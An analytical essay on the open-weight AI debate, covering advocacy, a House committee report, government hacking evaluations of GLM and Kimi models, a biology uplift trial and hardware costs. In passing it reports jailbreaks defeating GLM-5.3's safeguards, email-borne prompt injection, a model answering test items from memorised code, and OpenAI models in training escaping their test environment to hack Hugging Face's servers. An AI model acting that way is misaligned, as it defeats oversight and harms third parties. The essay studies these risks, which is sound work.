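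Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a more specific case in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026). He asks readers to imagine a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them, but if she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. Gladstein's argument concerns the user's safety, while the usual safety argument against publishing weights concerns the safety of third parties. Someone could accept his argument and still worry about what a criminal would do with the same model.

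Gladstein also argues that open models are easier to access. Closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, he writes, which excludes billions of people, but nobody can stop anyone from downloading an open model. This overlooks free accounts, and people who can download a model can't necessarily run it. He concedes that the models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. His best evidence is that he supplied dozens of human rights advocates with AI assistants, which they used to build things like apps for the families of jailed dissidents. That is good evidence that AI helps activists, but to show that they need open weights, he would have to compare them with activists who use closed models. He also asks why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, although Google and OpenAI had signed the July letter and Amodei had rejected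 a ban.

Editorial writers at the Hindustan Times think open weights benefit countries and smaller laboratories. They value open weights because no foreign government can then switch off a nation's AI overnight. They accept that weights cannot be recalled, but regard this as a problem to work out and care most about who writes the rules. Carolina Rossini, who teaches public interest technology at the University of Massachusetts, makes a more cautious argument from sovereignty. According to UMass (2026), she wrote in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de São Paulo that open weights can give countries more autonomy, but that lasting independence also requires wider access to computing infrastructure.

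### The House chairmen's report

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. They compared the models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

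The chairmen agree with the industry letter about access. They found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States lacks a competitively priced open alternative. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation examined whether Americans have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The twelve recommendations include building up American open-weight AI and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

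The chairmen object mainly to the models' Chinese origin, but their safety argument applies to open weights from any country. They report that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) can build complete cyberattacks on its own, nearly as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also say that because the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. An American open model with the same abilities would have the same weakness, so replacing Chinese models with American ones might reduce dependence on China but wouldn't make dangerous weights safer to publish.

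The claim about dependence also needs sorting. The chairmen write that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. These restrictions could hurt a company that counts on the next version but would not stop the copy it already runs, so the comparison with telecoms equipment is imperfect. The chairmen respond that people can rename and adapt a model and build it into other products, which makes it harder to find and replace than a radio on a mast.

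### From GPT-2 to rivalry with China

The emphasis of the debate has changed several times. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it maliciously, for instance to produce spam. It released larger and larger versions over nine months and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then outsiders had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of compute. The main dispute was about harm, and critics such as Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at NVIDIA, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared.

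By 2022 and 2023, supporters of openness spoke of "democratising" AI, in the various senses that Seger and colleagues distinguished. Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion was the best-known case. Safety remained in dispute. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", as Mozilla's chief technology officer recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*. A few months later, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* countered such fears with the claim that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Because this claim ties access so closely to safety, anyone who doubts that openness makes AI safer seems to oppose public access.

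The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then ran a consultation, ordered by President Biden, on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. It received 332 comments, according to *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024). In its July 2024 report, the agency judged that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*. But it advised the government to keep watching for dangers and prepare to act.

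Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* praised the agency for concentrating on marginal risk. This focus was real progress on the safety question because it shifted the argument from whether open models are dangerous to how much risk they add. But low marginal risk is only a reason not to forbid publication, and it does not show that publication widens access. The finding of low marginal risk also applied to the models of 2024, so it cannot settle whether a much more capable model is safe to publish now.

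From 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's models, American politicians increasingly discussed openness as a contest with China. In April that year, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. The committee complained, among other things, that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, according to The Japan Times' *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims* (2025). This is a problem with hosted access, which a company can avoid by running the weights on its own computers. A speaker at a House hearing the same month warned that if China surpassed the United States in open-weight models, it could take the lead in the world's AI infrastructure, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on DeepSeek*. In March 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued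 in *Two Loops* that China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other.

People still use older arguments alongside this one. Latam-GPT, a project to build a language model for Latin America, promises on its website to help with "democratizing the access" to tools for regional development. Tech Policy Press's *What does AI sovereignty mean for Latin America* asks in response who will have the infrastructure to build on the model.

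### What researchers have counted

This sequence comes from a selection of prominent texts, and other texts might give a different one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) surveys large-scale studies of how people discuss AI and notes that they are still fairly rare. One study covers thirty years of New York Times articles and finds growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Another sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate social harms, and a balanced view of risk. Neither study's categories separate claims about safety from claims about equal access.

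The comments to the NTIA come closest to a usable sample. In April 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball, who favours open models and had submitted a comment himself, gave all 332 to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. He reported in Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* that Gemini and a second model, Claude 3 Opus, each estimated that about 80% of the comments broadly favoured open-source AI. He had no time to check this by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. He found that nearly all the organisations in favour of bans or severe restrictions were AI safety nonprofits. The percentages do not show how many commenters argued from safety and how many from access.

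The comments are also a poor guide to public opinion. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, found that the commenters were not a representative sample and that most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome. Hardly any consumers took part. The agency had asked about 52 questions, and most commenters answered only one or two. Aaronson also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The poll does not directly contradict Ball's figures, because it asked only about powerful models and many of his commenters wanted the newest models to stay closed at first. But anyone who cites 80% support should say that the figure covers people who sent comments to a government agency.

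Word counts can mislead because the same word can have different meanings. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's website and publications and found that talk of safety was rare from 2016 to 2018, became established in 2019 and increased fivefold in 2023 and 2024. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, but the word was then mostly a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. "Open" is at least as ambiguous. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) analysed 98 concepts of openness from different disciplines and notes that in AI the word has taken on positive associations from open-source software. A rise in its use could therefore reflect more published weights, or just more companies using the word for its positive associations.

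### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone who makes these claims has something to gain. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, lists interests on every side. Open models threaten the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. NVIDIA benefits when many organisations train and run models, especially if none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face needs people to share models, and academics like Artzi need open ones for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, and leaves Google out of his discussion. The Hindustan Times adds that Amodei's remedies would favour companies that already own a lot of compute. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that open models do a third of the work but earn only 4% of the money, and calls that gap "the prize".

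A speaker's financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. Artzi, who is scathing about the motives involved, still writes that the security and safety reasons for caution "are not invalid". If Anthropic says that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, other people can test the model, and Anthropic's financial interests will not affect the result. Likewise, NVIDIA claims that open weights give customers more control, and its earnings do not affect whether that is true. Amodei agrees with NVIDIA's claim even though his company sells closed models and might have preferred to deny it, which makes the claim somewhat more credible.

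DoorDash signed the July letter, and four months later the House chairmen named it as a user of Chinese open models. It has an interest in cheap models, but its use of the Chinese models is also evidence that open weights widen access, at least for a company with its own engineers.

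## Testing the claim that publication is unsafe, or safer

"Open models are dangerous" and "openness makes AI safer" are both too vague to test. The standard way to make such claims precise is a six-step method that Kapoor and 24 colleagues adapted from threat analysis in computer security in February 2024. The assessor names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of marginal risk, asks how easily defences can adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

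Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their view, none of the six could show by itself that open models added to the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong. They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators could run on a phone or laptop, users could tune them to depict a particular person, and their use had already harmed people.

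The same method therefore led to opposite conclusions about two threats in the same year, which is a good reason to distrust any single verdict on open models. The finding of thin evidence is also old, since it concerned models such as Llama 2, and today's open models can do things in cybersecurity that no model could do then. The method still works, but someone has to apply it again to each new generation of models.

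### The threat and the existing defences

Hacking alone covers several threats. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, lists helping to write malicious software, finding unknown flaws and building reliable attacks on them, and running long scams in which a model wins a victim's trust with little human supervision. In the ChinaTalk interview *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, he also discusses how governments could further train open models such as GLM and Kimi to turn them into cyber weapons.

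The danger of publishing a model depends as much on the attacker as on the attack. An intelligence agency already employs skilled hackers, so a published model may save it money without giving it any new ability. A petty criminal who cannot write code may gain a lot from the same model.

Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and they have always had the advantage of needing only one of the many flaws that defenders have to worry about. Defenders respond by layering their protections, so that one failure does not expose everything, and by paying people to report flaws. The safeguards around closed models have since become another defence, and the one that publication affects most directly.

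### What publication takes away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, withdraw or repair the model, which matters most when somebody misuses it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

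The case also shows that closed models' safeguards can fail, since the misuse happened before the company stopped it. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and ask assessors to check how well its defences work. People can remove a published model's trained safeguards, so assessors should judge it by what it can do, regardless of how often it refuses.

Mistakes in testing can do more harm when weights are published, because the developer can't repair copies that others have downloaded. Suppose testers overlook a dangerous ability in two models, one closed and one open, and somebody discovers it three months later. The closed model's developer can block the ability that week, but the open model will keep it, and the harm will last until defences outside the model improve enough to stop it. Users may also draw new abilities out of the same weights over time,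 by fine-tuning them or giving the model better tools, so a test before publication has to allow for abilities that nobody has seen yet.

The irreversibility of publication justifies testing a model before its weights are released, and allowing a larger margin for error when the possible harm is large. But irreversibility alone does not make publication unsafe. If a model adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, it will go on adding almost nothing, so its permanence is harmless.

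### How far open models trail in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and allowed five attempts at each. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 would normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

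They also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, five months after Opus 4.5's release, but did worse in the network than a weaker Claude model released seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI concludes that the leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

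The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the $85 cost of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with tasks a model sometimes solves, but they help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models elsewhere.

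The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were easier to attack than a well-defended real network. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because there were fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the gap between open and closed models might change, because in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and no open model in the study had matched them.

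The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that simply asked it to build attacks on known flaws. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so it provides evidence about safeguards but little about how useful the model would be to a bioterrorist.

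Both institutes then tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

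The institutes concluded from the one complete run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. Even so, the assessment shows that governments can test a model between its launch and the release of its weights.

| Open model | Tester | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
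|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking overall | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, all abilities | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

### Why a lag is not a measure of marginal risk

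These figures show that closed models could already do everything open models can, but a criminal cannot necessarily use those abilities in a closed model, so open models may still add risk. In CAISI's tests and the joint tests, researchers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on when the public uses them. The nonprofit SaferAI kept the safeguards on, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test.

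Suppose 1,000 criminals ask a closed model for help and its safeguards stop 900 of them. A developer then publishes an equally capable model, and 300 of the 900 can run it. The release has given 300 more criminals a capable assistant without advancing the technology. If the closed model's safeguards had stopped nobody, the same release would have added none. Marginal risk therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, which is not measured by how many months open models lag behind closed ones.

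It also depends on which open models are already out. Once anyone can download GLM-5.2, a second model of the same ability adds little risk. The method can therefore miss risk that builds up gradually. If every developer publishes a model slightly better than the last open one, each can correctly say that its own release adds very little, while the total risk from open models keeps growing. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing the new model with a fixed earlier baseline, such as the open models of a year ago.

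### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made the argument more urgent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed the model's weights by two weeks for safety work. Z.ai then published them. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release, had done five months earlier. The researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

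Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Kumari also reports an experiment in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Because the researcher was a professional, the experiment is better evidence of what an expert can now save than of what a beginner can do.

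Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. In scores Z.ai published itself, the model matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54.4% to its 78% at turning flaws into attacks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, a record for an open model in Irregular's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

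Irregular also found a problem that affects many such tests. Its researchers had planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy can reveal a planted flaw but not one that was always there, so scores on such tests may overstate what a model could do against real software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so comparisons between open and closed models may be less distorted than the absolute scores.

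Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic. As of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to the hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*. This is evidence for his view, because if the model had made devastating attacks easy for everyone, some trace would probably have appeared within a month. But it can't rule out a smaller effect, because criminals rarely announce which software they used, a model on a private machine leaves no records with its developer, and large attacks can take months to prepare.

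Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Despite this possible conflict of interest, results from CAISI and Irregular partly confirm Anthropic's findings. The article also notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That requirement mainly reduces the risk from amateurs.

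### How quickly defences can adapt

A lag of several months gives defenders time to prepare, if they can use the better closed models first. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, giving trusted organisations early access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the project's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

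Once a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair and every user has to install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may run a scanner on software that its maker stopped supporting years ago, so the length of the lag matters more to the hospital. An organisation that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system can do so within a lag of seven months, but not within a lag of four.

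Saxe argues that AI has favoured defenders so far, because it helps them remove flaws in bulk and monitor their networks. He notes that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and that it has never happened. He also thinks the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. He is probably right that attackers can't be denied access for long, given how quickly open models follow closed ones, but even a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use the time.

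### The biology trial

A model that scores well on tests of biological knowledge may still not help a novice do laboratory work. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures. The main question was how many participants would finish three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

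Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some secondary results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to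 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. It is still relevant to publication because the participants' models had no filters, and neither would a downloaded model. If such models gave beginners little help in 2025, publishing an equally capable model would have added little risk from beginners.

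This reassurance does not extend to the models of late 2026. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 already matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, so people can now download models that are probably stronger than the ones in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, and mention that newer tools make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. They did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Their participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not measure how hard it would be for a terrorist to obtain these. Finding out how far the danger has grown would take a new trial with current models and more experienced participants.

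### Whether more eyes make a model safer

Supporters of openness are right that publication lets more researchers examine a model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission, and Irregular also ran its tests on the published weights. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them.

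Whether this reduces harm depends on who has to act on what the researchers find. In open-source software, somebody reports a flaw, somebody else repairs it, and users install the repair because the flaw threatens them. The same can happen with a model that puts its own users at risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives the examples of a model that inserts hidden weaknesses into code or repeats foreign propaganda. Users are also at risk from hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that the model reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none worked, a useful result for anyone planning to let the model read their email. Companies that learn of such a flaw have a strong reason to fix their copy or change models.

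This process doesn't work when the user is the danger. If a researcher discovers that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, the person who wants the toxin will keep the old copy. The researcher can still use the finding to help the next developer or warn the authorities, but criminals might also learn from it which model to download.

Amodei has doubts about openness and safeguards, but in his July statement for Anthropic he points to research by the company and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer. If a developer could leave a dangerous ability out of the published weights without damaging the model's other abilities, outside researchers could check whether it had succeeded, and publication would not give the ability away.

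### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best recent case for giving defenders open models comes from Hugging Face. In 2026, OpenAI models that were still in training broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the safeguards wrongly flagged their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open models instead, CBS News reports. This shows that safeguards can block defenders when they urgently need a model. It also shows that keeping weights private does not make a model harmless, since the attacking models belonged to a closed developer.

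But it is one case, and a closed developer could have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's staff in advance. Open models are better for defenders whom nobody has approved, such as a small company attacked at the weekend. The signatories of the July letter say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', which is a sound argument for giving defenders such models, by publication or otherwise. But publication also gives attackers the same models on the same day, which removes the head start that Project Glasswing relied on. Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the risk was low, partly because they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

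Giving attackers and defenders the same model may help defenders much less in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei fears that attackers would be faster, partly because he assumes they could use widely available materials. His example of slow defence is the American effort to produce covid vaccines. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. In cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes complete a fix by sending out a software update.

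AI Frontiers points out that companies that synthesise biological material can also help defend against an attack, by refusing dangerous orders. Such checks may stop an attacker before anyone needs a vaccine, and they work whatever model the attacker uses. The Hong trial cannot show how much reassurance they offer, which depends on how many suppliers carry them out and on whether Amodei is right that the necessary materials are widely available.

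### Whether private weights concentrate too much power

Supporters of openness also see a danger in leaving the best models to a few companies. The AI Frontiers commentary calls the result "digital feudalism", in which workers, businesses and public agencies have to rent the tools they depend on. Some of these concerns are about fairness or prices, but they become a safety argument when the concentration could harm third parties. For instance, a government might take control of the few companies that everyone relied on, or a single fault might disable hospitals and banks at the same time. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* raises the first possibility, arguing that more open models would make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

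Kapoor and colleagues discuss the risk that systems relying on the same model will fail together. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that exposed a huge number of computers because so many used the same designs. Users can customise open models, so publishing weights might lead to more variety and fewer shared failures. But thousands of adapted models can inherit a flaw from the same base model, and it is still largely conjecture that dependence on one model causes failures to coincide.

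Publication also spreads power less than it might seem. Chips would still come from very few suppliers, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only a few wealthy companies will be able to afford to train frontier models. Publication also gives the model to the powerful. A closed developer can refuse to serve a foreign army, as AI Frontiers acknowledges, but nobody can stop that army from downloading published weights. And publishing a weaker model would not stop the kind of authoritarian state that Amodei fears most from building a stronger one.

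There is no test for this risk comparable to a simulated network, but that doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. The evidence for it comes from history and politics and mostly concerns whole markets over many years, so it better supports having some strong open models in the world than publishing any particular one. Publishing the fifth model of its kind adds little to the dispersal of power, just as it may add little to the risk of misuse.

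### Acting before or after the first disaster

The last step of the method is to state the uncertainties, and people who agree about them can still disagree about what to do. AI Frontiers would permit open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. It argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but later cybersecurity tests have made that claim out of date. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regards open frontier models as unsafe, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks.

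The writer Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable but argues against banning them now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he reasons that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins. He thinks campaigning for an early ban would fail and would use up the influence of people worried about AI. He wants to save that influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plan to seize power until it is ready. Criminal hacking would cause some billions of dollars in damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

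Alexander finds biological attacks more frightening, but expects warnings there too. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack he looked at killed no one. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough to make governments panic.

The main weakness, which Alexander acknowledges, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that none may happen between the two points. As a rough calculation, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If attacks that would alert the public happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in those three years is about 22%. If each doubling takes two months, the chance is about 47%. Alexander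 replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent, which would lower these percentages. He also argues that the hacking alone should alert people, but that would require governments to draw a conclusion about biological viruses from damage to computers.

Waiting for a warning before restricting publication is also risky because published weights cannot be recalled. Suppose the warning comes when models make attackers twice as effective, and governments need a year to respond. If that multiple doubles every four months, the latest open models will make attackers 16 times as effective by the time a ban begins, and the ban will not remove copies people have already downloaded. Waiting is safe only if the models published before the ban are still tolerable, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

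Alexander's argument is about what campaigners and legislators should do, and it gives a developer no reason to publish. Someone can oppose a ban as premature and still refuse to release a model that might cause the first disaster. His argument is strongest for hacking, where attacks are common and most of the damage is recoverable, and weakest for pandemics, where the first clear warning could be the catastrophe.

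### What a safety finding leaves undecided about access

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits against the marginal risk, or count what people lose if the developer withholds the weights. A developer could complete every step, find a small risk, and still not know whether the benefits would justify it.

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, the effect on a school's pupils depends on whether they get a hosted version with safeguards, an older open model or nothing. If tests find that publishing a model adds little risk, it is often because people can already get similar help elsewhere. But a nurse who has no credit card and lives in a country that the company does not serve may not be able to get that help, even if a criminal with a stolen card and a false name can.

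## Testing the access claim: what it costs to run a published model

Downloading a model costs little or nothing, but running it may take anything from a gaming computer to a room full of servers. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights while the model runs. Anyone who knows a model's size can therefore roughly estimate what it would cost to run.

### How to estimate the cost

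Memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight × 1.2

Chips needed = memory needed ÷ memory of one chip, rounded up

Cost = chips needed × price of one chip

A weight takes up two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Using fewer bits means rounding the weights more coarsely, which can make the model less accurate. The extra 20% is for temporary data, mainly stored results for the text the model is processing.

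Solaiman and colleagues made estimates of this kind in early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so it needs 405 GB at 8 bits, or 486 GB with the extra 20%. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the formula gives seven. Servers usually hold eight, which is also the minimum Solaiman and colleagues gave. At about $25,000 each, eight H100s cost about $200,000.

For DeepSeek V3, they counted eight H200s, a newer chip with 141 GB of memory, at $32,000 each, or $256,000 in total. They put the model's size at 1.3 terabytes, which is its size at 16 bits and more than eight H200s can hold. At 8 bits, its 671 billion weights take up about half as much memory and fit easily.

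### Three current models

Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 is about a quarter of its size. Muse Glimmer is a small model that Meta released in August 2026 for people to run on their own machines.

| Model | Weights | Memory needed | Chips by the formula | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 1,680 GB | 12 H200s | 16 H200s or 8 B300s |
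| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | 744 billion | 893 GB | 7 H200s | 8 H200s |
| Muse Glimmer at 4 bits | 30 billion | 18 GB | 1 consumer card with 24 GB | 1 consumer card with 24 GB |

The formula is least accurate for Kimi K3. The recipe *Kimi K3*, from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, also estimates 1,680 GB, but its H200 set-up uses two servers of eight. One reason is that the published file is 1,561 GB instead of the expected 1,400, because Moonshot did not round all the weights to 4 bits. With 20% added, the model needs 14 H200s, and anyone buying whole servers will end up with 16.

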